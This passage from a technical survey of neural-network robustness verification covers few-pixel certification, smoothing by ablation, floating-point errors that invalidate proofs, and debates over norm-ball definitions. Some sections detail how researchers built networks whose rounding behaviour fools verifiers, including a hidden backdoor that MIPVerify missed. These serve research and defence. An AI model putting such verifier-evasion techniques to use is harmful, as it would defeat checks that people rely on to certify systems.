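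The minimum of a linear function over a node again comes from a sum of drops. The verifier adds the l largest drops in the focus set to the k − l largest among all remaining pixels. Suppose k = 4, l = 2, and the drops for pixels 1 to 8 are 3, 9, 1, 8, 6, 5, 2 and 1. The largest total drop over the whole ball is 9 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 28. Over a node whose focus set has 3 and 2 as its largest drops, it is 3 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 22.

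If the bound does not prove a node robust, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than l pixels, a covering design divides it into smaller sets at the same level. For the node above, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair from the original set.
- If the focus set has exactly l pixels, the verifier adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. A node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 produces six new nodes, one for each other pixel.

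At level k, with k pixels in the focus set, there is nothing left to split, and a mixed-integer solver settles the node.

A proof at a low level can save a lot of work. If k = 5 and the focus set is a single pixel at level 1, one proof covers all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that include that pixel, so FocusBranch can discard every larger focus set containing it. Such a proof is plausible for a pixel in the corner of a digit image, which may have little effect on the scores. For other images, proofs at low-level nodes nearly always fail, and it is faster to start at level k, as the earlier tools in effect do. FocusBranch samples nodes at every level and starts at the level with the lowest estimated time.

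### Results up to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested eleven networks on 100 images each from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They excluded images that the network mislabelled and images for which σ-zero, an attack designed to change few pixels, found an adversarial example within the limit. Each verification tool had 30 minutes for each remaining image.

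| Pixels that may change (k) | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At k = 5, FocusBranch proved 641 of the 740 candidates (87 per cent), while the original CoVerD proved 100. FocusBranch's success rate fell to 57 per cent at k = 6, where there are 316 trillion sets of six pixels. Some of the unproved candidates may have adversarial examples that σ-zero missed, so FocusBranch may be able to prove a larger share of the robust images than these rates suggest. The 641 proofs at k = 5 give a certified accuracy of 58 per cent across all 1,100 images, and the attack puts the upper limit at 67 per cent.

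The new splitting method accounts for only part of the improvement. On one fully connected network with 70 candidates at k = 5, the earlier tool proved 31 and FocusBranch proved 61. FocusBranch still proved 56 when Deng and colleagues made it start at level k, which removes the step of adding pixels. Most of the gain on that network therefore had another source, probably processing many nodes at once on a GPU. The time limit also matters, since Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had allowed five hours per image.

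Colour images are much harder to verify. Changing three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes nine values, and the bounds were so loose that the mixed-integer solver had to do most of the verification. Deng and colleagues tried only ten CIFAR-10 images, only at k = 3, on a network with 4,852 units. FocusBranch proved four of the five candidate images robust. The earlier tool had proved three within the same time limit, on a different machine. The sample is too small to compare the two tools, and neither has been shown to handle large colour-image classifiers.

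### Voting over images with missing pixels

Other researchers obtain guarantees for larger networks by changing the classifier, as Gaussian smoothing does. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep s randomly chosen pixels and replace the others with a symbol that means "no information". A base network labels many such images, and the new classifier returns the most frequent label.

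If an attacker changes k of the d pixels, a random selection often misses all of them, and the base network then sees exactly the same image as before. The probability that the selection includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s)/C(d, s)

so the attack cannot change the probability of any label by more than Δ. If the original label has probability p and p − Δ is above one half, the label cannot change.

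For MNIST with s = 45 and k = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so a certificate requires the base network to return the same label for at least 88 per cent of selections. At k = 12, Δ exceeds one half, and no certificate is possible even if the base network returns the same label for every selection. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the image harder to recognise. With five pixels kept, accuracy on MNIST was 32 per cent.

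The next table shows the settings that Levine and Feizi found best. Half of all test images are certified for at least the median number of pixels, counting misclassified images as failures.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 93.02% | 7 |
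| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 76.15% | 16 |

These radii are larger than any tried with FocusBranch, and the ImageNet result uses ResNet-50, a network far larger than the exact tools can handle. However, each prediction takes 10,000 runs of the base network, each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence, and accuracy on unaltered colour images falls by about 15 percentage points. As with Gaussian smoothing, the certificates cover only the new classifier. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tightens the guarantee and extends it to whether the correct label stays among the few most likely ones.

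### Smoothing with random pixel values

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) replace pixels with random values rather than blanks. Each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes one of the other possible values at random. Their certificate is the best possible using only the probability p and no assumptions about the base classifier.

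Levine and Feizi calculate that this method has a median certificate of four pixels on MNIST, half the figure for ablation. On ImageNet, its median is a single colour channel of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels for ablation. They attribute the difference to the noise, which gives the base network no indication of which pixels are genuine. They calculate that, for an image of ImageNet size, an ablated copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a noisy copy that keeps about the same number of values.

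Lee and colleagues also measured how much their certificate misses. On black-and-white MNIST images, they could check every change of one or two pixels by exhaustive search:

| Pixels that may change | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The 15-point gap at two pixels arises because the certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same p, including ones more fragile than the real network. Using the structure of the base classifier can close the gap. For decision trees that test each yes-or-no feature at most once, Lee and colleagues compute the worst change exactly by working up from the leaves.

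## 2020 to 2026: when a proof fails on the running program

Almost every proof in the previous sections concerns a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses numbers of limited precision and rounds the result of nearly every step, so a proof can be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the deployed program. The verifier is also a program, so it makes rounding errors and can contain bugs.

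### How rounding changes a sum

The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits of a number. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2^24, but not 16,777,217. The order of addition therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. The second line gives the right answer.

Each unit of a network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. Some fast methods for convolutional layers rearrange the whole calculation. Two machines can therefore give slightly different scores to the same image.

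The differences are usually tiny, so they matter only where the margin is close to zero. Suppose the two-input example network has c = 2.0000001. Its lowest margin in the square is c − 2, or 0.0000001, so it is robust. But a program that stores c as a 32-bit number rounds it to 2, which makes the margin at (1, 0) exactly 0. This is a tie and counts as a changed label.

### Adversarial examples for verified images

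Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on small PGD-trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search has three steps:

1. Take a test image that the verifier has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. The aim is an image for which darkening by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
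2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball with the lowest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that point, and keep the changes that lower the margin, until rounding errors push it below zero.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, against five ways of computing convolutional layers in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The table shows for how many of the 32 images they found an adversarial example inside a ball that the verifier had certified as containing none.

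| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN library | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN library with Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit. In total the search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Jia and Rinard had darkened the images until there was no margin to spare, so this result does not mean that a quarter of all certificates are wrong. CROWN, which needs a larger margin because its bounds are looser, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. The danger is greatest when an attacker can choose the original image as well as the change.

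An attacker who designs the network can get a false robustness proof from CROWN too. Jia and Rinard built a network in which the input to one decisive unit has a maximum of exactly 0 over the ball. In exact arithmetic the unit never switches on, and CROWN proved the network robust. On all five implementations, rounding errors switched the unit on and changed the label. A final layer can multiply the scores by ten million, which makes the scores and the errors look like ordinary values. An attacker can therefore design a network to exceed any fixed allowance, so Jia and Rinard reject requiring a slightly larger radius or a minimum margin as a fix.

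### A backdoor that an exact verifier missed

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) made the error much larger. Its network contains a unit that adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. With ω = 10^17, even 64-bit arithmetic loses the 1 if the 1 is added to ω first. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solvers behind MIPVerify got 0, so MIPVerify treated the unit as never switching on. With three different solvers and 8,500 combinations of settings, MIPVerify missed the resulting change of label every time.

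Weights of 10^17 would alert anyone who inspected the network, so Zombori and colleagues split each one into a product of ordinary-sized weights across many layers. For ω = 2^54 and 50 layers, the weights average about 2.1, and MIPVerify still missed the change in more than 90% of cases.

They then used the unit as a hidden switch, or backdoor, in the small MNIST digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an exact robust accuracy of 95.62 per cent. The backdoor activates when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, and the network then outputs the next digit up, so it labels a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never activates the backdoor. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can activate it in any image, which reduces the true robust accuracy to zero, but MIPVerify again reported 95.62 per cent.

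Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that needs little computation, which is to change every weight at random by up to about a billionth of its size. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1 in magnitude. If the remainder is negative, the backdoor never opens. If it is positive, the backdoor still works, but it no longer depends on a rounding error, so the verifier can detect it. In a test of the second case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3 per cent of the images. The random changes did not affect the classifier's accuracy. The defence is specific to this attack, and Zombori and colleagues conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

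This attack exploited an error in the verifier, but a proof can also fail on the running program when the verifier is correct. Suppose one unit computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the network swaps two classes whenever the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof that ignores the swap is correct for the mathematical network. A machine that cancels the two large numbers first also gets 1, but one that adds from left to right gets 0 and swaps the classes. Researchers have since built networks of this kind whose harmful behaviour appears only in an environment the designer chose, so testing them on a different machine will not reveal it.

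### Planted counterexamples

A false "robust" verdict can easily go unnoticed. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of the proofs. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's 200 unrefuted proofs in 2026 are for the same benchmark, which is a further reason to doubt them.

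Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount the Marabou case and propose testing verifiers on networks with adversarial examples that the testers know about but the verifiers cannot easily find. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the ball and train the network to mislabel it by a very small margin. At the same time, they train the network against PGD so that attacks find no errors in the rest of the ball. They then discard every planted example that AutoAttack or PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps can find, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined, the mislabelled points lay less than a thousandth of a unit from the boundary between the classes.

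Any "robust" verdict on one of these inputs is false. Three well-known verifiers gave such verdicts:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh units | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could process the transformers. No tool gave a false proof on an ordinary ReLU network without pooling.

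The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and output the average inside it. The library computed these bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The developers have since fixed this. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, because they shared it. Zhou and colleagues could not determine the cause of Marabou's errors.

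The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. It also included 100 networks built from logical formulas by a construction like the one in the hardness proof. Fifty come from satisfiable formulas and 50 from unsatisfiable ones, so the right answer for each network is known. Ladner and colleagues list using such known answers in scoring as an idea for future competitions.

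### Counting errors at the competition

The organisers publish a count of each tool's errors, which combines false verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. In 2025 they counted twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and then allowing an error of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
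| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

These numbers are a poor measure of soundness. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. SobolBox had only two errors in 2026, even though its "robust" verdicts are not sound. A tool can also keep its error count low by entering few benchmarks.

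The organisers introduced the tolerance in 2025 after they found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding and say they had not seen it in earlier competitions. The tolerance changed 382 of SobolBox's "robust" verdicts from correct to incorrect, because counterexamples that had narrowly failed the exact check were now accepted. It also reversed the order of NNV and nnenum in the ranking.

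With a tolerance, a network can be robust under the exact definition and still have a counterexample under the relaxed one, so two contradictory answers can both be right. The 2026 rule therefore allows a tolerance on outputs but not on inputs. The input must lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any "robust" verdict on that instance is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise other tools.

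On the example network with c = 2.00001, the lowest margin in the square is 0.00001, so a tool that proves robustness is right. A tool that returns (1, 0) as a counterexample also gets full points, because the margin there is within 0.0001 of zero. The margin at (1.00001, 0) is negative, but a tool that returns it doesn't get full points because the point is outside the square. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its results, so it can't be used to determine which answer is right when a counterexample is extremely close to the boundary.

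### Rounding outwards

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as the verifiers DeepZ and DeepPoly do. With three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, which contains the true value. The final bound is slightly looser, but rounding can no longer produce a false proof about the mathematical network.

A proof about the deployed network must also allow for rounding in that network's own arithmetic, whatever order it adds numbers in. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, the paper behind a GPU verifier, handles the order of addition by moving the numbers in each sum to the next representable value. Such an allowance depends on how the deployed software works. According to Jia and Rinard, switching to Winograd's method or to a 16-bit format would either invalidate the guarantee or require a different analysis. PyRAT's developers claim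 it is sound under rounding only when it runs on a CPU, and in 2026 they entered it in competition on a machine with a GPU.

Outward rounding is harder to add to exact verifiers, because a mixed-integer solver makes many internal calculations that the verifier does not control. Some solvers use exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for neural networks. The bounds passed to the solver would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a deployed network that computed exactly too. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that could do this.

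### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers check programs instead of mathematical functions, so they can account for rounding directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One of the programs computes x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up too far. A software verifier should find this pair of inputs, whereas a verifier that assumes exact real-number arithmetic would prove that no such pair exists.

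On average, the eight tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one for 3 per cent and none for the rest. About one verdict in five was wrong, a worse record than that of the leading neural-network verifiers. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. Performance has improved since the first version of the benchmark came out in 2023, and the 2026 edition of the main software-verification competition includes the new version.

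### Networks that compute with whole numbers

The rounding problem is much easier to define for a quantised network, which stores its weights and values as small whole numbers, often of 8 bits. Manufacturers use such networks because they need less memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe each unit as a calculation in three steps:

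1. Multiply the inputs by whole-number weights and add the results.
2. Divide by a power of two and round down.
3. Replace a negative result with 0 and a result above the upper limit with that limit.

If the sum is 45 and the divisor is 8, the unit outputs 5 instead of 5.625. The addition involves no rounding, so every machine gets the same result whatever order it adds the numbers in, provided the running total fits in memory. A verifier can model these steps exactly.

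Verifying a quantised network requires a harder search, because each unit's output is a staircase with a step for every whole number, and linear programs cope badly with so many pieces. A proof for the original real-number network doesn't help, because quantising a network can break a property that held before. Verifiers therefore translate the network into logical constraints on individual bits. Henzinger and colleagues made this approach up to a thousand times faster by fixing values that the permitted inputs already determine, using no more bits than each value needs and removing repeated calculations.

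They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The proof, however, uses numbers with exponentially many bits, long enough for one number to hold a whole truth table. With a fixed width such as 8 bits, an adversarial example is short and a single run of the network confirms it, so the search for one is in NP, as it is for ReLU networks. The difficulty of verifying real 8-bit networks therefore comes from the staircases and the size of the networks, not from the long numbers this proof relies on.

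The binarised networks described earlier are the extreme case of quantisation. If a classifier has few possible inputs, running all of them on the target machine avoids the problem.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is a large program that relies on several others, and a bug in any of them can produce a false proof. A proof-producing verifier also records the steps of its proof so that a much smaller program can check them, and users then have to trust only the checker.

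For the example network with c = 2.5, the verifier could supply the three cases that branch and bound used earlier and, for each, the facts that keep h1 + h2 below 2.5:

| Case | Facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | h1 = 0, h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ −1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

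The checker confirms that the cases cover the square, and that the facts follow from the network and together imply the conclusion. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier chose the cases. A checker that handled average pooling correctly would have rejected the false proofs that auto_LiRPA caused.

For a large network, the list of cases in a proof can be enormous, because the verifier has to record every case that branch and bound closed. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production works only for the verifier it was built into and cannot test others. Even a checked proof applies only to the mathematical network, unless its rules model the rounding in the deployed one.

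Ladner and colleagues cite two papers on such proofs: *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. The competition does not yet require a proof for a "robust" verdict, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

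### What a certificate should specify

These problems matter more once regulators or customers rely on verification. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to assess neural networks and prove robustness properties. A proof applies to a product only if it matches the way the product computes. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations of a network their results cover. A certificate would then name the software, the number format, and the hardware if it affects the order of addition. Changing any of these would require a new proof.

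## 2018 to 2023: objections to the ball as a definition

Even a proof that holds for the deployed program covers only the changes inside the ball. Since 2018, researchers have debated whether those are the right changes to consider and whether a classifier should keep the same label under all of them.

### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped introduce the gradient-sign attack in 2014.

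Real attackers face limits other than the epsilon-ball. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image can draw the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, an attack many papers mention, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

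Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hardly visible, but the change is usually large in every norm. If a black-and-white digit contains a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels. The Hamming distance is 40, the ℓ2 norm about 6.3 and the ℓ∞ norm 1, all far larger than the radii verifiers usually handle.

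Defenders of the definition usually reply that the ball is a minimal test. An attacker who can make large changes can generally make small ones too, so a classifier that fails inside the ball is not secure. The ball also has an exact description, so a program can check it, unlike "every image that a person would accept". Calling the test minimal means accepting that a system can pass it and still be insecure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification, so a robustness claim that omits them is incomplete.

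Verifiers can also work with other sets. When an image rotates, only the angle varies, so one can divide the range of angles into short intervals, bound each pixel's value over each interval, and pass the resulting boxes to an ordinary verifier. For more complicated changes, one can put an image-generating network in front of the classifier and verify the two as one network. The proof then covers every picture the generator makes from a chosen region of its inputs, but no others. Both approaches need a precise description of the permitted changes, which is hard to give for "every program that does the same damage".

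### Changes that alter the true label

The ball can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images of digits so that people see a different digit but the network's label stays the same. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples.

For each of 100 MNIST images, their program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to choose what to change in the original. One member of the team also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

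| Permitted change | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average when it succeeded) | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label for 96 but agreed with people on only 63. People had relabelled the other 37, so a network that always kept the original label would have scored about the same. On the images altered by hand, agreement fell to 12 per cent. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed a label that was no longer right for many of these images.

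An ordinarily trained network agreed with people on 33 per cent of the images they had relabelled at radius 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at that radius agreed on none. There were only about 20 such images, but every robust network did worse than the ordinary one in all three tests.

A network can be this insensitive and still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are tidier than the full range of digits people can read. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8. Nearly all the pixels are close to black or white, so changing one by 0.4 rarely moves it across 0.5, and a network can rely on this count even under attack.

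Choosing a better radius does not fully solve the problem. Every image has some distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. If the radius is larger than that distance, a network that is robust within the ball must give both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. A smaller radius leaves out larger changes that are harmless to people but may still fool the network. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by comparing each new image with labelled examples.

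### How far apart the classes are

One reply is that researchers can choose a radius small enough to keep the classes apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

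| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the smallest distance is more than twice the usual radius.

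If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius r by choosing the class with the nearest member. After a change of size r, the original class is at most r away and every other class is more than r away, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness does not inherently reduce accuracy on such data, and attribute the loss seen in practice to current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

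However, distances between the images in a dataset do not show that the true label stays fixed within each ball. The MNIST distance of 0.737 is more than twice 0.3, yet people gave a different label to about a fifth of the images that the program had altered by up to 0.3. These altered digits lie between the images in the dataset. The CIFAR-10 distance is nearly seven times the usual radius, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the altered images that fooled their best network no longer fitted the original label. Smaller radii make the reply more convincing, although Tramèr and colleagues report no human labels for MNIST at 0.1.

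### No classifier is robust at every input

Any classifier that uses at least two labels must fail the robustness test somewhere. If two Boolean inputs have different labels, we can turn the first into the second by flipping the bits where they differ, one at a time. The label must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in one bit and have different labels, so the classifier is not robust at either of them, even to a single flip.

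The three-input neuron from the section on Boolean classifiers, which outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, gives an example:

(0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 0)

The outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the neuron is not robust at (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1). For real-valued inputs, one can repeatedly halve the line segment between two differently labelled points, each time keeping a half whose ends have different labels. The ends eventually lie within ε of each other, however small ε is.

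In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) conclude from this argument that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and call continuing efforts to deliver robustness misguided. To demonstrate the problem, they tested 13 binarised networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a solver to look for two inputs that differ in one value and get different labels. The solver found such a pair for every network, in less than six seconds for ten of them.

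The mathematics is right, but the conclusion does not follow for local robustness, which concerns one input at a time. The two-input example network with c = 2.5 is robust at (0, 0) with radius 1, and a verifier that reports this is correct even though the network is not robust at any radius at (1.25, 0), where the margin is zero. The solver in the experiment could also choose both inputs, which did not have to look like digits or photographs.

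### Asking for robustness only at genuine inputs

A classifier can be robust at every input it is meant to receive without being robust at every possible input. Suppose a device sends one bit three times, so the only genuine inputs are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the classifier takes a majority vote. Flipping one bit of a genuine input never changes the label. The classifier is not robust at (1, 0, 0), where flipping either 0 changes the label, but the device never sends that input.

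Izza and Marques-Silva reply that the genuine inputs are seldom known in advance. A distribution inferred from data rests on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and an unlikely input can still occur. This objection is fair against anyone who presents certified accuracy on a test set as a guarantee for all future inputs. Certified accuracy supports the weaker claim that the classifier would be provably robust at about the same share of new inputs from the same source.

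*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes the global requirement near the boundaries between classes. The opposite question is whether a classifier is robust nowhere in a region. An attack that succeeds on every sampled input suggests this but does not prove it, since a single unsampled robust input would refute it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places this question one level above local robustness in the standard hierarchy of hard problems.

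### Abstaining near a boundary

A classifier can satisfy a form of global robustness if it may decline to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "abstain" output and requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label, unless at least one of them receives "abstain".

Their construction outputs a label only if a Lipschitz bound guarantees that the original network is robust within ε/2 of the input. Two inputs within ε of each other therefore cannot receive different labels, because the original network would have to assign both labels to their midpoint, which lies within ε/2 of each input.

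In the example network with c = 2.5, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance. For ε = 1, the classifier must therefore abstain unless the margin is above 1 or below −1. Along the line x2 = 0, it chooses A when x1 is below 0.75, chooses B when x1 is above 1.75, and abstains in the gap of width 1 between them.

A classifier that always abstains also meets the definition, so accuracy has to be measured separately. Leino and colleagues reached 63 per cent accuracy on MNIST, counting abstentions as errors, with guarantees for an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. An attacker can still prevent an answer by pushing an input into the gap where the classifier abstains. This may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not if the system must act at once.

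### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The objection about true labels depends on what counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions in the literature. Write h for the classifier, c for the rule that gives the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The altered input is an adversarial example if:

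- the prediction changes: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- the prediction differs from the original true label: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- the prediction is wrong at the new point: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Suppose the true rule is "A and B" but the classifier has learned only "A". The table shows four single flips of an input (A, B).

| Flip | Prediction | True label | Prediction changes | Differs from original label | Wrong at new point |
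|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → (0, 1) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) → (1, 0) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | no | no | yes |
| (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | no | yes | no |

The second row is an invariance-based example like those of Tramèr and colleagues. The three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the true label is the same throughout the ball.

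Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition because under it a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Under the first two, even a perfect classifier can appear to have no robustness at all. This happens, for example, when the true label depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, since flipping any bit changes the label. But checking the third definition requires the true label of every altered input. Those labels are available when a complete reference exists, such as the lookup table for the aircraft system at its grid points, but not for photographs, so verifiers use the first two definitions.

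The number of changes an attacker needs can depend heavily on whether the attack must change the prediction or make it wrong. In one experiment, Diochnos and colleagues used random 100-bit inputs, labelled 1 only when certain bits were all 1. The learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. If the true rule has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million satisfies it, so the algorithm almost never gets such an example and keeps all 100 bits. Changing its prediction then takes about 50 flips on average, but producing a wrong prediction takes only about 10.

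### How flips increase the error rate

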